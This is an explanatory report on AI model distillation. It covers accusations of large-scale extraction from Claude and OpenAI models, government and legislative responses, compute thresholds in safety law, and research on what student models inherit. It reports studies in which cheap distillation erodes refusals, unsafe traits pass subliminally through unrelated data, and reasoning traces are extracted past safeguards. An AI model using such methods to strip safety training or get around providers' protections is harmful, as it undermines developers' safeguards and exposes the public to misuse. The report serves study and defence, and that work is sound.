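In 2026, leading US companies increasingly presented distillation as a matter of national security. On February 23, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, a figure that eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* repeats. Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, evidence from other providers. It attributes just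 over 150,000 of the exchanges, about 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

The Frontier Model Forum published its brief on the same day. The Forum concedes that people use every method on its list for harmless purposes, which makes abuse hard to detect. It defines adversarial distillation as involving only malicious actors. The CNAS definition covers large-scale extraction through unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary, or of any company under such a country's jurisdiction.

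OpenAI's definition is wider. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published in September, defines the term as any systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another. Unlike the other two definitions, this one would probably cover an American graduate student who breaks OpenAI's terms for harmless research.

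To suggest how much the Chinese companies could have gained, CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of Ai2 that the exchanges reported by Anthropic contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens. The quantity is certainly large enough to matter, but CNAS admits that outsiders can't measure the effect, because they would have to train the same model with and without the copied data, and they have neither the data nor the money. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than in abstract puzzles, a pattern equally consistent with distillation and with the companies concentrating on skills that customers pay for.

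CNAS infers a benefit from the companies' behaviour, arguing that such expensive campaigns would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they were not worthwhile. This makes some benefit likely but gives little indication of its size. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip* (2026) adds evidence that the practice is widespread. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs.

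OpenAI's September account covers a single campaign. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI noticed the first activity on July 1, saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and had counted 15,000 suspicious users by July 28, when it says it stopped the operation. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the link and declined to provide more "for security reasons". The account is therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI detected an organised campaign than of who ran it.

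The US government sided with the companies. On April 23, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation in a memorandum, NSTM-4. According to CNAS, the office promised to share information with American AI companies and hold the foreign entities accountable. ASIS International, a security industry association, quotes the memo's allegation that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. eSecurity Planet reports that the agencies advise companies to share intelligence and to change their models' responses when they suspect malicious distillation.

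When CNAS published its report in June, stronger measures required new legislation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act had passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in April. It would create a public list of entities that carry out such campaigns and authorise sanctions that freeze their assets. The Commerce Department can already restrict exports to a company by putting it on the Entity List, but it does not currently treat answers sent through an API as exports of a controlled item, so a listed company might still be able to query American models lawfully. Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department regulate such access.

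China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on September 9. According to eSecurity Planet, the ministry said that they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique. The second point is correct, since American companies distil their own models and sell distillation tools to customers, but it does not address the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

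Some Americans also oppose a crackdown. Garry Tan, chief executive of the start-up investor Y Combinator, said of Chinese distillation, "I would do nothing", according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026), which links to TechCrunch's September report. Tan suggested "an American distillation regime", under which US developers of open-weight models could also learn from the leading proprietary models. This would remove a disadvantage for US developers who obey the terms, since the terms mainly restrain those who comply. It would also reduce the return for companies that pay for frontier training, and it would not settle which of the resulting models are safe to publish.

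In July, Techdirt criticised Anthropic for saying that it opposed a ban on open-weight models while, in Techdirt's view, seeking to ban "everything that makes them good". Nvidia had organised an open letter defending such models, which OpenAI and Google signed a few days after its publication and Anthropic did not. OpenAI still campaigned against unauthorised distillation. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, presents the practice as a danger to safety and national security. OpenAI would also benefit commercially from preventing it, which is a reason to examine the safety claim separately but does not make the claim false.

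None of these government measures prohibits a developer in the United States or Europe with an account in its own name from publishing a student model, but they could still affect the work. If providers alter their answers when they suspect distillation, a researcher who sends thousands of similar requests may unknowingly collect a damaged dataset. Sanctions on a Chinese company could complicate dealings with it, including for developers who use its models as teachers. The supply of those teachers may also shrink. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all access to overseas computing.

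### Safety laws and their compute thresholds

Laws on AI safety apply regardless of who owns the teacher's outputs. The main ones in Europe and California identify dangerous models largely by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to document the model, publish a summary of its training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use 10^23 training operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. The Act exempts free and open-source models from most of the documentation duties, but not from the summary or the copyright policy. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and allow anyone to use, change and redistribute them, which rules out research-only licences.

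The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk above 10^25 operations, whether or not the model is open. The provider must then notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

Most people who fine-tune a model fall outside these rules. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

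California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. These developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. High revenue alone does not bring a company's small student model under the act.

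These thresholds can miss a capable student, as a rough calculation shows. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a seven-billion-parameter base model trained on six trillion tokens needs

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 operations.

Fine-tuning a student model on a billion tokens of a teacher's text adds about 4 × 10^19 operations, less than a five-thousandth of the computation already used to train the student. The total is one-fortieth of the EU threshold for systemic risk and one four-hundredth of California's. The teacher may have needed 10^26 operations to acquire the abilities its text demonstrates, but the student's total doesn't include those operations.

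EU law counts the computation spent on generating synthetic data. The Act's preamble includes synthetic data generation in the total, along with pre-training and fine-tuning, and the Commission's guidelines do the same. This adds little to the total, because generating text takes far less computation than training the model that generates it. Generation takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If a teacher uses 100 billion parameters for each token, generating a billion tokens takes 2 × 10^20 operations. Even 400 billion tokens, the upper estimate for everything the three Chinese companies took from Claude, would require about 8 × 10^22, which is less than 1% of the EU threshold. California's definition does not mention synthetic data.

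Regulators use computing thresholds because developers can calculate the figure before training begins, and because the thresholds spare thousands of small projects from rules meant for a few large companies. Most seven-billion-parameter student models should probably be exempt. But the thresholds are less reliable for distilled models, whose abilities depend less on the computation their own developers used.

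New York's legislature tried to close the gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, as well as any model distilled from one of them if the computation for the new model cost more than $5 million. That second threshold would cover a company making a large student model but not a university fine-tuning a small one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

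The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10^25 operations, based on criteria such as benchmark results, the quality of its training data and the number of its users. A developer whose student model performs far better than its size would suggest therefore cannot rely on the computing threshold alone.

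## What a student model takes from its teacher

A student model gets some of its abilities from its teacher, so the amount of computation used to train the student is a poor guide to what it can do. The student often does not learn the teacher's refusals along with those abilities, and it sometimes learns habits that nobody meant to copy. A developer therefore has to check the student's abilities, refusals and unintended habits separately, even if the teacher behaves well.

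### Style and skill

The first evaluations of Alpaca and Vicuna suggested that developers could reproduce most of ChatGPT's ability for a few hundred dollars. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitation models. They gathered ChatGPT answers that people had posted online, including about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, and fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this text.

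About 70 paid raters compared the imitators with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, and judged roughly 70% of the imitators' answers to be as good or better. But on benchmarks of factual knowledge, academic subjects and programming, the imitators scored no higher than the base models they came from, and sometimes lower. Training on more of ChatGPT's text did not help, but starting from a larger base model did.

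The imitators had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When the researchers asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, ChatGPT and the best imitator both gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitator's was completely wrong. Raters without expertise or much time could easily miss such errors. The researchers also left programming questions out of the human comparison because raters could not reliably check the answers, which probably made fluent writing count for more.

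Gudibande and colleagues attributed the failure to the amount of data. ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA had, and they thought it unreasonable to expect a fine-tuning set perhaps a thousandth the size of the original training text to make up the difference.

Narrow imitation worked much better. Starting from ten examples, the researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers about Wikipedia facts, then trained a model only on those. The model's accuracy on a benchmark of similar questions quickly approached ChatGPT's. So even in 2023, a student could gain real ability in a subject that its data covered thoroughly. Tencent's mathematics experiment, which used about a million solved problems, fits this pattern.

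### What reasoning traces add

Reasoning traces extended this success to harder problems. In January 2025, DeepSeek described R1, a model that learned to work through problems at length through large-scale reinforcement learning, and released a set of smaller students. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and one based on Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. DeepSeek fine-tuned the Qwen students on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1, and ran no reinforcement learning on the students.

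DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model needed a teacher. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 by reinforcement learning alone, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the distilled model of the same size did significantly better on every benchmark. According to *Scale or Reason?* (2025), the distilled model averaged 71.55 and the model trained by reinforcement learning averaged 58.45. Mistral ran a similar comparison with a 24-billion-parameter model and found a much smaller gap, 60.71 against 58.91. The benefit of distillation evidently varies a lot with the teacher, the student and the quality of the alternative training.

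R1's traces showed its students how to check their work and change course. But these students also started from much stronger base models than the 2023 imitators, and DeepSeek made this comparison on reasoning benchmarks, not on general knowledge, where the imitators had failed. So the traces can't account for all of the improvement since 2023.

To rule out exposure to reasoning traces during a base model's initial training, the researchers also applied reinforcement learning alone to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The resulting model significantly outperformed both GPT-4o and Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-Math-7B. Developers can therefore build some of this ability without a teacher's traces, though the traces reduce the resources needed. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective,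 but that exceeding current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

An experiment that OpenAI published in November 2026 comes closer to isolating the effect of traces. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a teacher of the same class as GPT-6 Astra carried out programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI trained two copies of one student on the records. One copy received the teacher's full reasoning traces, while the other received only the summaries that OpenAI shows to ordinary users. OpenAI then gave both copies a light round of reinforcement learning and tested them on two cybersecurity benchmarks.

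| Benchmark and conditions | Trained on summaries (%) | Trained on full traces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning, largest budget | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after, largest budget | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench, after, small budget | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning, largest budget | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after, largest budget | 30.6 | 38.4 |

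The budget is the amount of text a student may produce while working on a problem, which OpenAI counted in weighted tokens. At the largest budget, about 520,000, full traces gave better results throughout. At about 16,000, the student that learned from summaries did better on ExploitBench. Perhaps a student that has learned to reason at length runs out of tokens, although the scores alone cannot confirm this. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) likewise reports that, after reinforcement learning, the advantage of exact traces persisted at higher budgets. A developer who tested these two students only at the small budget would have misjudged which was more capable.

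Reinforcement learning also made the traces less important on SEC-bench Pro. The student with full traces scored almost nine times as high as the student with summaries before reinforcement learning, and about a quarter higher afterward. These scores don't show how much the second student learned from the summaries, because 日本時事新聞 gives no score for a student that received reinforcement learning but none of the teacher's work.

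OpenAI concluded that large numbers of full traces, even from permitted work, would give a student skills that it could apply beyond the original tasks, and that protecting the traces limits this transfer. The company plans to repeat the test with other students and training methods. It has also made the traces much harder to obtain. In its internal tests, attempts to extract the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra's. Future students of proprietary models will probably rely more on summaries and final answers, while full traces will remain available from open-weight teachers.

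### How much outputs alone can transfer

Leading US developers see copying a model's core abilities as a realistic threat. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier collects and how much computation it can use for training. CNAS adds that the student's developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask the teacher and how often.

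Evidence since 2023 supports the view that a student can learn particular skills from its teacher. It gives less reason to expect the student to match its teacher in every area, which Gudibande and colleagues thought would take an enormous and far more varied dataset. Even with the larger datasets of recent years, the clearest gains have mostly been in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a developer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones.

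Sometimes a student model hardly needs its teacher. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), researchers at CTGT, a company that markets AI to the finance industry, trained two versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. One learned financial reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The other received hints about its own mistakes and trained on its own corrected answers. The two did equally well in every repetition of the experiment. The model apparently already had most of the ability it needed for this task, and training taught it to use that ability more reliably.

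Part of the disagreement is over whether a teacher's text gives a student new knowledge or brings out something the base model could nearly do already. Sceptics are right that the second effect makes distillation look more powerful than it is. In either case, though, the published model can do more, which matters for assessing its potential for misuse. The distinction affects how much of the result can be attributed to the teacher, and whether other developers could have reached the same result without that teacher.

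A student model can also improve on subjects the dataset doesn't cover. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa et al., 2026) found that fine-tuning an open model on a strong model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap between the two models on related dangerous tasks.

### Why refusals are easily lost

A student learns to refuse harmful requests only if its training teaches it to, and ordinary task data contains very few refusals because developers rarely ask a teacher for anything it would decline. Ten thousand worked algebra problems, for example, don't show how to respond to someone who wants help with fraud. Some of a proprietary teacher's protection also comes from separate software that its owner uses to check requests and responses, so it never appears in the teacher's answers.

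The base model may have had its own refusal training, but fine-tuning can weaken the effect of that training because it adjusts the same parameters that produce refusals. If none of the new examples reinforce refusing, nothing in the process prevents this weakening. Developers who notice the damage can add safety examples to repair it.

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, measured this with Meditron-7B, a medical model, as the teacher. They asked it 48,000 questions from public medical datasets and fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 25,000 of the answers. The whole process cost about $12. The questions were harmless, and the researchers supplied no safety labels or examples of refusals.

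They then wrote 50 harmful medical requests, on subjects such as forged prescriptions and self-harm, and gave them to the student, the teacher and the base Llama model. Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, marked 43 of the student's answers (86%) as unsafe, compared with 33 of the teacher's and 23 of the base model's. When the student was trained on a smaller set of 5,000 examples, 76% of its answers were still marked unsafe.

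Fifty prompts leave considerable uncertainty. If they were a random sample of such requests, the student's true unsafe rate would plausibly lie anywhere from about 74% to 93%, and the teacher's from about 52% to 78%. These 95% ranges overlap slightly, but both models answered the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt is more informative. Jahan and Sun report that the two models' verdicts differed on ten prompts. Their unsafe totals also differ by ten, so the student must have given the unsafe answer in all ten cases. If each disagreement had been equally likely to go either way, a result this one-sided would occur about once in 500 attempts.

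The difference also appeared in a larger test, which used harmful prompts that Vicuna generated by rewording a set of originals. On 5,000 of the reworded prompts, the student gave unsafe responses 65% of the time, compared with 49% for the teacher and 48% for the base model. The sample is less informative than its size suggests, because Vicuna produced around 100 variants of each original.

Other parts of the study are weaker. Jahan and Sun call Meditron safety-aligned and report that it gave a substantive answer to only 14% of the 50 prompts, but Llama Guard classified 66% of its answers as unsafe. This means at least half of its answers counted as both a refusal and unsafe, so one of the two measures is probably unreliable, and human reviewers could have determined which.

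The evidence that the student acquired the teacher's medical skill is also weak. Jahan and Sun compared the wording of the models' answers to harmless questions, and on one common measure the student's answers were less similar to Meditron's than the unmodified base model's were (0.42 against 0.50). The study supports the claim that cheap training on harmless answers can make a model more compliant, but not that it made this model a competent medical adviser.

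### Distillation on harmless tasks

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, September 2026) studied students that already had good refusal training. Three small models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, each learned from a larger model in the same family. They trained on the harmless dataset that Databricks employees wrote for Dolly 2.0.

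In this older form of distillation, each student learned to reproduce the human-written answer and to match the teacher's probabilities, with equal weight on each.

The researchers also varied the format of the training text. Chat models normally receive conversations with special markers separating the user's words from the model's. One set of students trained on text with these markers and another on plain text, but all were tested with the markers, as in normal use. Two of the safety tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, measure how often each student complied with harmful requests.

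| Student and test | Before distillation (%) | After, plain text (%) | After, chat format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

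Training in the chat format made every student more compliant on both tests, but by very different amounts. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench more than tripled, while Llama's rose by only four points. A developer who ran only one of these tests could easily miss the problem. Training on plain text usually did less damage, but the students also learned less. Llama's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 19.8 to 24.8 with plain text and to 29.0 with the chat format.

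Much of the damage occurred even without a teacher. When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned the students in the chat format on the employees' answers alone, Gemma complied with 53.2% of the SORRY-Bench requests and Qwen with 31.9% of those in HarmBench, about the same as after distillation. Llama, however, complied with more HarmBench requests when it had a teacher, 39.8% compared with 22.5% without one. Replacing a teacher's answers with human writing, as Databricks did, may therefore do nothing to preserve the base model's refusals.

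To explain these results, Budathoki and colleagues examined the models' internal activity, where earlier work had found that chat models represent refusal largely along one direction. Distillation in the chat format shifted this direction and made it less useful for telling harmful requests from harmless ones, while distillation in plain text mostly preserved it. They attribute the loss mainly to the format the student receives. Their figures make this less clear, because the large increases for the chat format occurred only when both teacher and student used it. When only the student did, Llama's HarmBench rate was 13.4%, barely above its starting rate.

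These experiments make OpenThinker3-7B's low safety score less surprising, since nothing about useful reasoning traces would have protected its refusals.

Counting refusals can also miss a decline in safety. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether a question about groups of people requires treating the groups differently. For example, a Catholic diocese may have a legitimate reason to prefer a Catholic as its director of religious education, but a company has no legitimate reason to consider ethnicity when it hires a software engineer. At first, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was right only 39% of the time, and it refused or evaded the question in more than a quarter of its responses.

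Fine-tuning a student model on a teacher's explanations raised the student's accuracy to about 68%, but made some of its own explanations more harmful. When asked about a diocese, the student answered correctly, then added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. Pan and colleagues had instructed the teacher to avoid elaborating on harmful ideas, but some of this material still got through. Further training removed most of the problem. A test that recorded only accuracy and refusals would have shown only improvement and missed the harmful explanations.

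### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Offensive explanations are at least visible to anyone who reads them, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reported that a teacher can pass on a trait through text that appears unrelated to it.

In a typical experiment, Cloud and colleagues instruct a teacher model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter removes any answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers. The researchers fine-tune a student model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats, and ask for its favourite animal. The student names cats much more often than it did before fine-tuning. The researchers found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in the open-weight Qwen2.5 7B.

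The effect requires the teacher and student to be closely related, usually because they began as the same model. Their parameters are then almost the same, so a change that makes the student better at imitating the teacher's numbers also tends to make its other behaviour more like the teacher's. Unrelated models' parameters don't correspond in this way, so most openly published students of proprietary models seem to be at low risk from this effect. It matters more to developers who use a large Qwen model to train a small one, or who train a model on its own earlier outputs, though even models in the same family may differ too much for it to occur.

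A preference for cats is harmless, but the same process could pass on a weakness in the teacher's safety training. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of such a weakness transfers. They used Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, each as both teacher and student. They weakened the teacher's refusals to five degrees, and each time collected its answers to the same harmless prompts, drawn from a pool of 1,000. They trained students on these answers, and a control student on answers from the normal teacher. GPT-4.1 then judged every model's responses to 100 harmful requests.

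To express the result as a single number, they compared the increase in the student's unsafe answers with the increase in the teacher's:

transfer ratio = (student of weakened teacher − control student) ÷ (weakened teacher − normal teacher)

A ratio of 0 means nothing transferred, and a ratio of 1 means the student worsened as much as the teacher did. At the strongest setting for Qwen, the rates of unsafe answers give a ratio of (60 − 6) ÷ (92 − 4), or about 0.61. For Llama, it was (33 − 2) ÷ (97 − 1), or about 0.32.

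The two models also responded differently to smaller changes in the teacher. With Qwen, a teacher that gave unsafe answers 23% of the time produced a noticeably worse student, which gave them 12% of the time. Llama's student stayed at 5% when its teacher reached 45%, but rose to 25% when the teacher reached 94%. König and colleagues suggest that Llama's stronger safety training protected it from the effect up to a point.

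The control students barely changed. They gave unsafe answers 2% of the time for Llama and 6% for Qwen, compared with 1% and 4% for the normal teachers. Budathoki and colleagues found large losses, but these results suggest that harmless training does little damage when there is little of it and the text comes from the same model. The weakened teacher is therefore the likely cause of the other students' decline.

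It is unclear whether all of this transfer was hidden. A teacher with weakened refusals might also write fewer warnings or sound more eager to please when it answers harmless questions. A student could learn that style directly from the text, and a careful reader might notice it there. König and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their results with those from a randomly altered teacher, which would show whether the loss of refusals specifically was responsible for their results.

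### Whether one fine-tuning method explains the effect

In their paper's title, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to a cheap and popular method of fine-tuning. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If W₀ is one of the model's original tables of weights, the model uses

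W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B and A are two much smaller tables, r is the rank, which limits how complicated the addition can be, and α controls its strength. Nief and colleagues suggest that, at some ranks, the student finds a way to match the teacher's numbers that is entangled with the teacher's preference.

Researchers trained Qwen and Gemma student models using LoRA at many different ranks. The teacher's preferences passed on weakly at very low ranks, more strongly as the rank increased, and then weakly again. The preference for cats passed on most strongly at rank 8, and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, and they found no sign of it in Llama 3.1.

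The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's first message. Qwen's default prompt states its name and its maker. Before training, the model answered "wolf" to questions about its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. At rank 32, a student trained and tested with the default prompt answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time, but the same student did so only 12.9% of the time when tested with no system prompt. Switching off the LoRA addition at just the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect for cats and eagles.

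This is good evidence that subliminal learning is fragile, and it makes dramatic claims about hidden traits spreading through all synthetic data less plausible. The effect is still relevant to a release. LoRA takes little compute, so many people who publish small student models use it, including Jahan and Sun, Budathoki and colleagues, and Pan and colleagues. Models are also often used with the same default prompt they were trained with, and in one condition where the prompts matched, the student chose wolves 97.9% of the time. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not test their explanation on the GPT models where Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably.

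König and colleagues' main experiments also concern preferences, not refusals. They used a version of LoRA at rank 16 and say that full fine-tuning might change their results. Repeating their measurements with full fine-tuning would show whether a teacher's weakened refusals are as fragile a trait as a preference for wolves.

The problem may extend to AI agents, which use software tools as well as write text. Dang and colleagues (2026) found that a student agent could pick up its teacher's unsafe behaviour even after keyword filtering of the training data. Keyword filtering is therefore an incomplete check on a dataset of agent records, though it is still useful for finding openly harmful material.

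### A teacher's censorship that did not transfer

By contrast, the teacher in CTGT's experiment, DeepSeek V4 Flash, has a strong and well-known tendency to avoid or soften many subjects that are politically sensitive in China, which many American customers would not want. Yu and colleagues wanted to know whether gpt-oss-120b would learn this tendency along with financial reasoning.

One test used pairs of similar questions, one about China and one about another country. For example, the teacher blamed the famine of China's Great Leap Forward on bad weather and poor management, and declined to give a death toll. When asked about the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine, it blamed Stalin and forced collectivisation and gave a death toll of three to five million. Comparing the two answers distinguishes a reluctance to discuss China from a general reluctance to discuss famines.

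Four models from other American companies scored each answer for censorship on a 100-point scale. Across 76 pairs of questions on core political topics, the teacher's answers to the questions about China scored 45.45 points higher than its answers to their counterparts. The difference was 0.43 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and -1.39 points for the student trained on the teacher's outputs. The student had improved at finance but showed no sign of the teacher's censorship.

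The result agrees with the other evidence. Text about financial reasoning contains few examples of how DeepSeek answers questions about Chinese history, just as it contains few examples of how a teacher refuses to help with fraud. The student and teacher also come from different companies, so subliminal learning was unlikely. A student that learned from DeepSeek's answers about politics, or that came from the DeepSeek family, might behave quite differently.

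CTGT also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It offers its own finance models, and banks are more likely to accept training data from a Chinese teacher if they believe its censorship does not pass to the student. The company has published its questions, scoring rules, data and models, so an independent group could repeat the test with those other students.

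## Checking a synthetic dataset before publishing it

Publishing a student model and publishing its training data are separate decisions, because a developer can test the student but not every later model that the dataset could train, including ones far stronger than any available at release. For *It's All Training*, PleIAs and its partners trained models of 56 million to 13 billion parameters on the same synthetic text, then asked them about 500 Wikipedia subjects. The source articles supported 16% of the smallest model's statements and 46% of the largest's, although the largest was trained on less than a third as much of the text.

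Anyone can also search a dataset for dangerous answers without training a model or getting past its refusals. Models trained on the dataset will learn to refuse only if the examples teach them to, so PleIAs made about 20% of the factual questions in its corpus call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. Even if a developer includes good refusals, users can delete them before training.

### What to look for

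The most obvious problem is a harmful request that the teacher model answered. The request alone doesn't show whether the example is unsafe, so the answer has to be checked too. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an open classifier that judges models' answers by their content. A request for arson techniques, for example, can get a safe answer about how investigators examine fires. An answer is unsafe if it opens with a refusal but then gives the procedure.

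Dangerous technical detail can also appear in answers to innocent questions, so searching the prompts won't find all of it. In an example from Lenin and colleagues, the answer to a question about pesticide toxicity turns into a method of synthesis after several paragraphs. A cautious answer may still contain usable instructions, so *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) scores how specific an answer is separately from whether it refuses.

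Teacher models may repeat personal data from their training text or from documents in the prompt. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents had posted passwords, keys to software services and recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets. Even text without names can be traced to a person by its exact wording, so *HelpBench* (2026) rephrased the questions it took from Reddit.

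Abusive text is easy to find when it contains slurs, but much of it doesn't. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write statements about minority groups, about half of them intended to be hateful. Only 1.8% of the statements contained slurs or profanity.

The hardest material to judge is dense specialist text in which each entry is harmless on its own. A textbook might include any one of ten thousand correct answers about failed laboratory procedures, but together they could be used to train a capable assistant in a field where such help is dangerous. To detect this risk, a developer has to measure how much of the dataset covers each sensitive subject and ask a specialist how advanced that material is.

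### Records and duplicates

Screening starts with a record of the teacher model, date and full prompt for each item. When reviewers find a bad item, they can use the record to find other items from the same template or source document. The multilingual safety dataset in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) has such a record for every item, including its template, language, harm category and scores from an automatic judge.

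The text of a synthetic dataset may not identify the teacher, the model that wrote it. *Apertus* (2025), on an open multilingual model, describes filtering names such as "OpenAI" and "Anthropic" out of training examples so that the model would not misidentify its own origin. This is sensible for training, but it removes the clearest sign of which model wrote the text, so the dataset needs a separate field for the teacher's name.

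A prompt also shows only what the developer asked for. When Hartvigsen and colleagues had people rate GPT-3's responses to 62 prompts meant to produce toxic statements, about two-thirds of the responses were toxic, so labels copied from the prompts would have been wrong for the other third.

The next step is to remove duplicates, because a model is more likely to memorise text that it sees repeatedly, which is especially harmful when the text contains personal data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing both exact and near-duplicates for this reason. *MixtureVitae* (2025) removed exact copies but kept near-duplicates from different sources, because an earlier project had found that removing them made its model worse. For screening, it is enough to group near-duplicates so that reviewers don't mistake many versions of one item for separate items.

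### Classifiers

Personal data and harmful text need different tools. For personal data, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a free model that runs on a laptop and marks eight kinds of information, including private people's names, addresses, account numbers and passwords. The model can miss uncommon names and new types of password, and it sometimes flags placeholder passwords. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee anonymity. Brach and colleagues used a Microsoft tool with extra rules for keys and wallet phrases. It masked something in 0.47% of text fields, but they still describe their release as "not guaranteed anonymous".

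*CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a way to save money when screening for harmful text. A cheap classifier scores each item for toxicity, accepting those below 0.1 and rejecting those above 0.5, and a language model judges only the items in between. The drawback is that the language model never checks items the classifier confidently misjudged, which may well include politely worded abuse.

The best current classifiers still make many mistakes. Lenin and colleagues report an average F1 score of 83.6 out of 100 on six tests. F1 combines the share of harmful text that a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Harmful and harmless answers on a subject share much of their vocabulary, and classifiers can also flag harmless phrases such as "kill the lights". An early version of the HaloGuard classifier based its output mostly on the prompt instead of the answer. When tested on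 pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, it classified only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. A developer can run this test on any classifier before relying on it.

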